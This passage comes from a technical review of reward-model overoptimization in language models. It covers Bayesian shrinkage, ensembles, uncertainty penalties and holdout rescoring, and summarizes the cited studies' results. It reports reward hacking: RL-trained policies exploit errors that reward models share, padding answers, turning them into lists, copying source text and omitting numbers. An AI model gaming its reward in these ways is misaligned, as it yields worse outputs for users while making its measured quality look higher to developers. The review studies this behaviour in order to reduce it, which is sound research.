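Companies that run thousands of online experiments have the past data that Smith asks for. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Meta, where teams launch product changes that test well and then tend to overestimate their benefits. The simplest correction, global shrinkage, estimates τ² from earlier experiments and applies it to every new one. In simulations with the correct prior, this removed the average bias among the selected experiments at every selection threshold. When true effects had much heavier tails than the normal prior assumed, global shrinkage could do worse than no correction because it shrank large true effects too much.

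The hybrid method adjusts the prior variance for each experiment. With a prior mean of zero and an estimated effect u, it replaces τ² with (u² + τ²)/4. The table shows the result when τ² and s² are both one.

| Estimated effect | Global shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Large estimates stay almost unchanged. Mudd and colleagues tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with using the unadjusted first result to predict the second, global shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%.

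Using this method for reward models could be a mistake. It shrinks extreme estimates relatively little, which is right when the true effects have heavy tails and the errors are normal. Errors in a large experiment should be close to normal because they are averages over many users. But if a reward model's errors have heavier tails than the true quality of the outputs, an extreme score is more likely to be wrong and should be shrunk more.

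The same paper identifies a case where a Bayesian does need to adjust for selection. If a company tests one change repeatedly and analyzes only the tests that passed, shrinking each result separately will not remove the bias. A developer would face the same problem after scoring one answer several times with a noisy judge and keeping only the highest score.

### When the assumed errors are wrong

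The no-disappointment result holds under any prior, but only on average over that same prior, so it doesn't show how a wrong prior performs in reality. Suppose that h is really ½ but a developer uses 0.8. In the earlier example with unit variances, best-of-16 has an average raw score of 2.50 and a true value of 1.25. The developer forecasts 2.00, so shrinkage has reduced the overstatement from 1.25 to 0.75. With best-of-1,000 the overstatement is 1.37, because it still grows in proportion to the raw score. If the developer shrinks the scores too much, true values exceed the forecasts on average.

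Assuming the wrong shape for the error distribution can do more harm than using the wrong h. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The score's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90% of outputs and 5 for the other 10%, and the developer cannot tell which outputs are in which group. The table compares the correct posterior mean with the one obtained by assuming normally distributed errors with the same overall variance.

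| Score | Correct posterior mean | Assuming normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.34 |

A score of 5 almost always comes from an unreliable output, so a developer with the correct model would prefer an output that scores 2. A developer using the normal model would keep the raw ranking and pick the output that scores 5. The AI Safety Camp team found a similar pattern when the error's standard deviation varied randomly between actions. At very high scores, the expected true value fell back towards the prior mean.

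The team calls the wider problem a second-level Goodhart's law. An agent that maximizes an approximate posterior mean is still maximizing a proxy, so it will favor actions for which the approximation is too high. The team hopes that this proxy is closer to the truth than the raw score, but doubts that adding a distribution over priors would help, because the first prior should already contain everything the designer knows.

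### Why separate data may not help

A natural check is sample splitting, which uses one part of the data to make a choice and another to evaluate it. This removes the winner's curse when the estimates are unbiased, because the random errors in the two parts are independent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that sample splitting can fail when the evaluation relies on a fitted model that is systematically wrong.

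In the first example, the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose until the dose reaches 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data, predicts a benefit of 0.995 at the highest dose, where the true benefit is zero. The line's mean squared error over all doses is only about 0.003, so it looks excellent in ordinary tests. Fitting a second line to separate data doesn't reveal the error, because it produces the same line.

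Shrinkage itself can cause the problem. In their second example, an agency assigns people to location A or B, and a personal characteristic x raises the outcome by b per unit at both locations. Nearly everyone in the past data went to B, so there is little evidence on whether x matters everywhere or only at B. Ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, splits b equally between an effect of x at both locations and an additional effect at B. It therefore predicts a slope of b at B but only b/2 at A, so people with negative x appear to be better off at A. If x has a standard normal distribution and each person is assigned to the location with the higher predicted outcome, the average prediction is about 0.20b, but the true average is zero. Fitting the model to new data from the same source produces the same split.

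This is consistent with the no-disappointment result. Ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a normal prior centered at zero, and that prior makes it equally plausible that x matters only at B. In that case, people with negative x would do better at A than predicted, again by an average of 0.20b. The two errors cancel on average, but the agency faces only one of these situations and will not soon learn which from more data of the same kind.

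Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, with employment chances set so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Evaluations based on fitted models still showed gains of around 60%. For a language model, scoring the selected outputs with a second reward model is a similarly weak check if both reward models were trained on the same kind of comparisons. New human judgments of the optimized policy's outputs would measure the remaining overstatement directly.

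### Averaging over wrong answers

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) questions whether uncertainty about the true objective makes it safe to optimize hard. Demski had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for high scores also selects for noise, but withdrew the claim. If each candidate objective is somewhat wrong, a weighted average of them is also somewhat wrong, so strong optimization may eventually exploit it too.

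Bayesian guarantees usually require realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses considered is exactly true. Without it, Bayesian updating may fail to correct even a systematic bias that is visible in the data. Demski therefore puts more trust in calibration, the requirement that nobody could improve the estimates by consistently raising or lowering those of a given size.

Even if the true objective is among the hypotheses, the output with the highest average value may be bad under it. Suppose three candidate objectives have equal weight. One output is worth 3 under the first two and −5 under the third, and another is worth 0 under all three. The first output has the higher expected value, 0.33, but is a bad choice if the third objective is the true one. Choosing it pays off on average if the weights are correct, but may not if they are wrong.

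Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticizing, agreed in the comments that realizability is necessary, but replied that designers can include more of what they know, in particular that losing any one important thing would be very bad. In the example, if the first output scored −10 under the third objective, its expected value would be −1.33, and an expected-value maximizer would choose the safe output. This protects only against losses that the designers have thought to represent.

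Demski points out that calibration also cannot ensure the accuracy of extreme values that have rarely come up before, and best-of-n with many draws selects mostly from those.

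## Do uncertainty-aware reward models reduce exploitation in practice?

Shrinkage and pessimism both require an estimate of how uncertain each score is. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate this and then lower the scores that look unreliable. In most tests, this improved outputs, whether the reward model was used for selection or training, and it reduced or eliminated the drop in quality under heavy optimization. Estimates based on disagreement between reward models miss errors that all the models share, and optimization still exploits those errors.

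### Ways to estimate the uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Where the comparisons determine an answer's score, the models should agree. Elsewhere their scores may vary, and the variance across models serves as the uncertainty estimate. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, which would distort both the variance and the lowest score across models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

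A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. Most reward models compute a vector of features h(y) from an answer and then take a weighted sum, U(y) = w·h(y). The method keeps the features fixed and replaces the single weight vector w with a normal distribution over weight vectors. If that distribution has covariance matrix A, the variance of the score is hᵀAh, which takes one pass through the network and a matrix multiplication. The Laplace approximation is a standard way to find A. It fits the weights as usual, measures how sharply the training loss curves around them, and inverts that curvature. For Bradley–Terry comparisons this gives

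A = (P + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·dᵢdᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

where dᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features in pair i, pᵢ is the fitted preference probability, and P is the inverse covariance of the prior. The variance is large for answers that differ from others in directions the comparisons rarely covered.

The method still assumes that the score is linear in the features. Suppose that among short answers, each extra paragraph adds 0.5 ± 0.05 to the fitted score. An answer with 40 extra paragraphs then gets a bonus of 20 ± 2. The uncertainty grows with length, but the method still assigns almost no probability to readers disliking very long answers. It also can't detect a flaw that the features don't represent.

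Other reward models output a distribution directly. This distribution mainly describes how much people's judgments vary, rather than how little the developers know. If a thousand labelers split evenly between two answers, the distribution should be wide even though the average preference is well established. For an unfamiliar answer, the network has to extrapolate the width as well as the score. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a model to output a preference probability and a confidence, given N example comparisons in its input. They prove that their training loss is lowest at a confidence of 2 + N/λ, where λ is the weight on the prior. With λ = 0.5, this confidence is 4 for one example and 18 for eight, however familiar the two answers are. It is useful for steering the model with examples, but it is unlikely to fall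 when a policy produces something strange.

### The first ensemble experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles of five reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the training labels because human labelers often disagree at about that rate. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

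In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, all three rules beat a single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones, though these percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and then fell under the mean, but it did not decline under the two cautious rules.

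The cautious rules were less successful with PPO. Without a KL penalty, they reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. Stopping it with a single reward model took a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The ensembles' benefit added to the gains from using larger reward models or more training data.

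Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are versions of the pessimistic score from the previous section. A very large β gives the mean, a very small β gives the lowest score, and a normal posterior gives the variance penalty with a weight of 1/(2β). With a KL weight of 0.01, this formula gives a variance weight of 50, but Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n with a weight of 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned weight may be compensating for badly calibrated variances.

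### Real preference data and shared mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models had nearly the same accuracy, 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different candidates, out of 16, more than half the time.

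In best-of-n summarization, the output selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separately pretrained members raised it to 90%. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and using the lowest score generally did worse.

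In PPO runs, the training reward sometimes rose while scores fell on the evaluator, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more declines, so the first evaluator had probably overstated the gains.

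Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent and described five:

- In dialogue, about half of the trained policy's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Those summaries also shared passages about twice as long with the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
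- They also left out most numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting one wrong.

The ensemble failed to stop these habits because its members favored them too.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose two reward models score three answers to the same question. The last three columns show the combined scores under each rule that Coste and colleagues tested, with a variance weight of one.

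| Answer | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Off-topic answer | 0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.75 |
| Padded list | 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.99 |

Only Model 1 overrates the off-topic answer. The mean still ranks that answer above the direct one, but the two cautious rules correct the mistake. Both models overrate the padded list by about two points, so every rule ranks it first and the variance penalty barely changes its score.

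In general, write model i's score for an answer as Uᵢ = V + B + Eᵢ, where B is the error that all the models share and Eᵢ is the model's own. Then

U₁ − U₂ = E₁ − E₂.

B cancels, so no measure of disagreement depends on it, however large it is.

As with the leaderboard judges earlier, averaging more reward models reduces only the errors specific to each model, not the errors they share. Suppose true value has a variance of 1 across answers, and the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, all independent. Real differences in value then account for 50% of the variance in one model's scores, 62.5% for the mean of five models, and at most 67% however many models are averaged. A developer who treated the disagreement between models as the whole error would put the share at 94% for five models and shrink the scores far too little.

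In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for the KL-penalized optimum. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true value approaches what it would be if developers had optimized the average of all reward models the same training process could produce. The ensemble therefore recovers the best policy if that average is correct, but it does not remove any bias in the average. The gap between the two values shrinks like 1/√n for n reward models, but the constant in the worst-case bound is exponential in the size of the rewards divided by β. They did not test ensembles experimentally.

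The reward models in an ensemble share more errors as the policy moves away from their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move the policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

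### Weighting the members of an ensemble

A process reward model scores a partly finished solution by estimating the chance that it will end in a correct answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attaches several scoring heads to one network and combines their scores in two steps. First, a small second network learns from separate data which heads to trust on which problems. The method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/β₂), where r is that head's score, so lower scores count for more. If two equally trusted heads give 0.9 and 0.5 and β₂ is 0.2, the combined score is 0.55 instead of the plain average of 0.7.

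The test used an 8-billion-parameter model on four sets of questions with images. Average accuracy was 51.8% without selection, 55.0% for best-of-16 with a standard process reward model, and 56.5% for best-of-16 with the new model. Dropping either step lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The average squared error of the predicted success rates fell by 17%. These gains are modest, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.1 points on each set across three training runs. Choosing among 16 outputs also gives little opportunity to exploit errors in the scores.

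One problem this method targets is an error that all the heads share. The heads are trained on labels that often measure how frequently a strong model finished the solution correctly, so their scores are too high when a weaker model has to finish it. If every head gives 0.9 where the correct score is 0.5, the reweighted score is still 0.9.

### Changing what the score depends on

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model designed to remove shared errors, such as a bonus for length, from the score itself. The model describes each answer with a list of non-negative factors θ₁, θ₂, … and computes the score as Σ θₖΦₖ, where the non-negative weights Φₖ are the same for all answers. It treats both factors and weights as random quantities with priors that favor values near zero, so each answer activates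 few factors, and a factor keeps a substantial weight only if it helps explain many comparisons.

With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter base model, the method's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74.2%, against 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. This is direct evidence that the method reduces one error reward models share, which is scoring answers higher for being longer. But it would still reward any feature that predicts people's choices in the training data, even if a policy could later overuse that feature.

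The evidence from training policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with PPO, tested them on eight benchmarks, and reported average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models. But the eight results average to gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and most of the 7.5 comes from a single trivia benchmark. On the second model, four of the five rival methods had a higher average. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training, preferring the trained version in 51% of judgments and the starting version in 31%. This shows that training helped, but an ordinary reward model might have helped as much. In a separate best-of-n test, gold reward eventually fell with an ordinary reward model but not with the new one.

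### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

An ensemble asks several models for an opinion, but a developer can also check how unusual an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n with a method that robotics and game-playing researchers use in reverse, to reward exploration. They take the internal features T(y) that a frozen reward model computes in an early layer and train a small network P to predict them from ordinary answers by the same language model. The prediction error should be small for typical answers and large for strange ones. The method then picks the answer with the highest value of

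U(y) − λ·‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

after putting both terms on a common scale. Training P requires no human labels.

The main test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and up to 512 draws. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all numbers of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
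|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and added 9.6 points at 512 draws. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the new method's peak accuracy with the old method's final accuracy. On the two harder sets, selecting by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's scores, so those scores made the selection worse.

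Choosing answers by familiarity alone also came within a point of the combined method at 512 draws on GSM8K. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing typical, correctly formatted answers rather than from detecting inflated scores. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

Accuracy depended on what P predicted. When P predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful P fitted the features better but selected slightly worse answers, because it could also predict the features of strange answers.

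This approach can catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, provided the answer looks unusual. It would miss a padded list if the language model often wrote them. It also penalizes good answers for being original. Yu and colleagues prove that the method beats best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, where the reward model is right about familiar features and may be wrong about the rest. The proof assumes that an answer's true value depends only on the familiar features, so unfamiliar ones can never make an answer better.

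### Scoring the winner again

Some judges score the same answer differently each time, so the winner's score is inflated by luck. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study how to forecast the winner's value without that inflation. With three scores per answer, they pick a winner using two and evaluate it with the third, then rotate the roles and average the three results. The forecast is unbiased if the scores are independent, but it describes selection with two scores instead of three. They prove that with only K scores per answer, no method can give an unbiased forecast of selection using all K for every possible score distribution.

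Removing the bias makes the forecast noisier. For two equally good answers with 16 scores each and normal noise of standard deviation σ, the higher average overstates the winner's value by 0.14σ and has a mean squared error of 0.063σ². The rotating method has no bias, but its mean squared error is 0.118σ². Using one new score for the winner as the forecast avoids the restriction on K. Choosing among 16 answers with four scores each takes 64 calls to the judge, and a 65th gives an unbiased forecast. A single new score is noisy, so this works best when averaged over many prompts.

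Scoring the winning answer again corrects the estimate of its value but doesn't change which answer was chosen. The new score removes only the part of the error that varies between scorings. If half of a score's variance comes from an error that stays the same whenever the judge scores that answer, and the winner was chosen using three scores, then on average 75% of the winner's excess over its true value reappears in the new score. If a reward model always gives the same answer the same score, the whole error reappears. Shah and Li tested their method only on synthetic scores.

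### Information about the output or a change of divergence

A divergence penalty uses an output's rarity under the reference policy as a substitute for information about whether the reward model has misjudged that output. Rarity was an exact guide to noise in the earlier model where people rated each output separately. It is less reliable with real language models because almost any specific long answer is rare, including an ordinary one that the reward model scores accurately.

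Two outputs with the same score get the same density ratio under every f-divergence covered earlier, so changing the divergence cannot separate an ordinary answer from an equally scored one that exploits a fault in the reward model. An uncertainty estimate can separate them by lowering the suspect output's score. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.25, subtracting one point from that score makes the output's density ratio about 55 times smaller than the other's.

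If an overrated output is rare under the reference policy, the divergence penalty limits how much probability that output can gain, even when no uncertainty estimate flags the error, as with the padded list.

Two of the studies combine ensembles with one other remedy, a KL penalty. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty only one-twentieth as strong with a cautious ensemble as they did without the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies at several KL strengths and found that separately pretrained ensembles gave a better trade-off between reward and KL distance, so they describe the two remedies as complementary.

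Yu and colleagues come closest to comparing an uncertainty penalty with a different divergence. They argue that the chi-squared sampler of Huang, Block and colleagues is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to have misjudged them. But their main experiments compare caution with the plain reward model and with variants of itself, not with the chi-squared sampler. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave other f-divergences to future work. None of these studies' main results show, for a fixed reward model, whether a developer gains more from an uncertainty penalty or from replacing KL with chi-squared.
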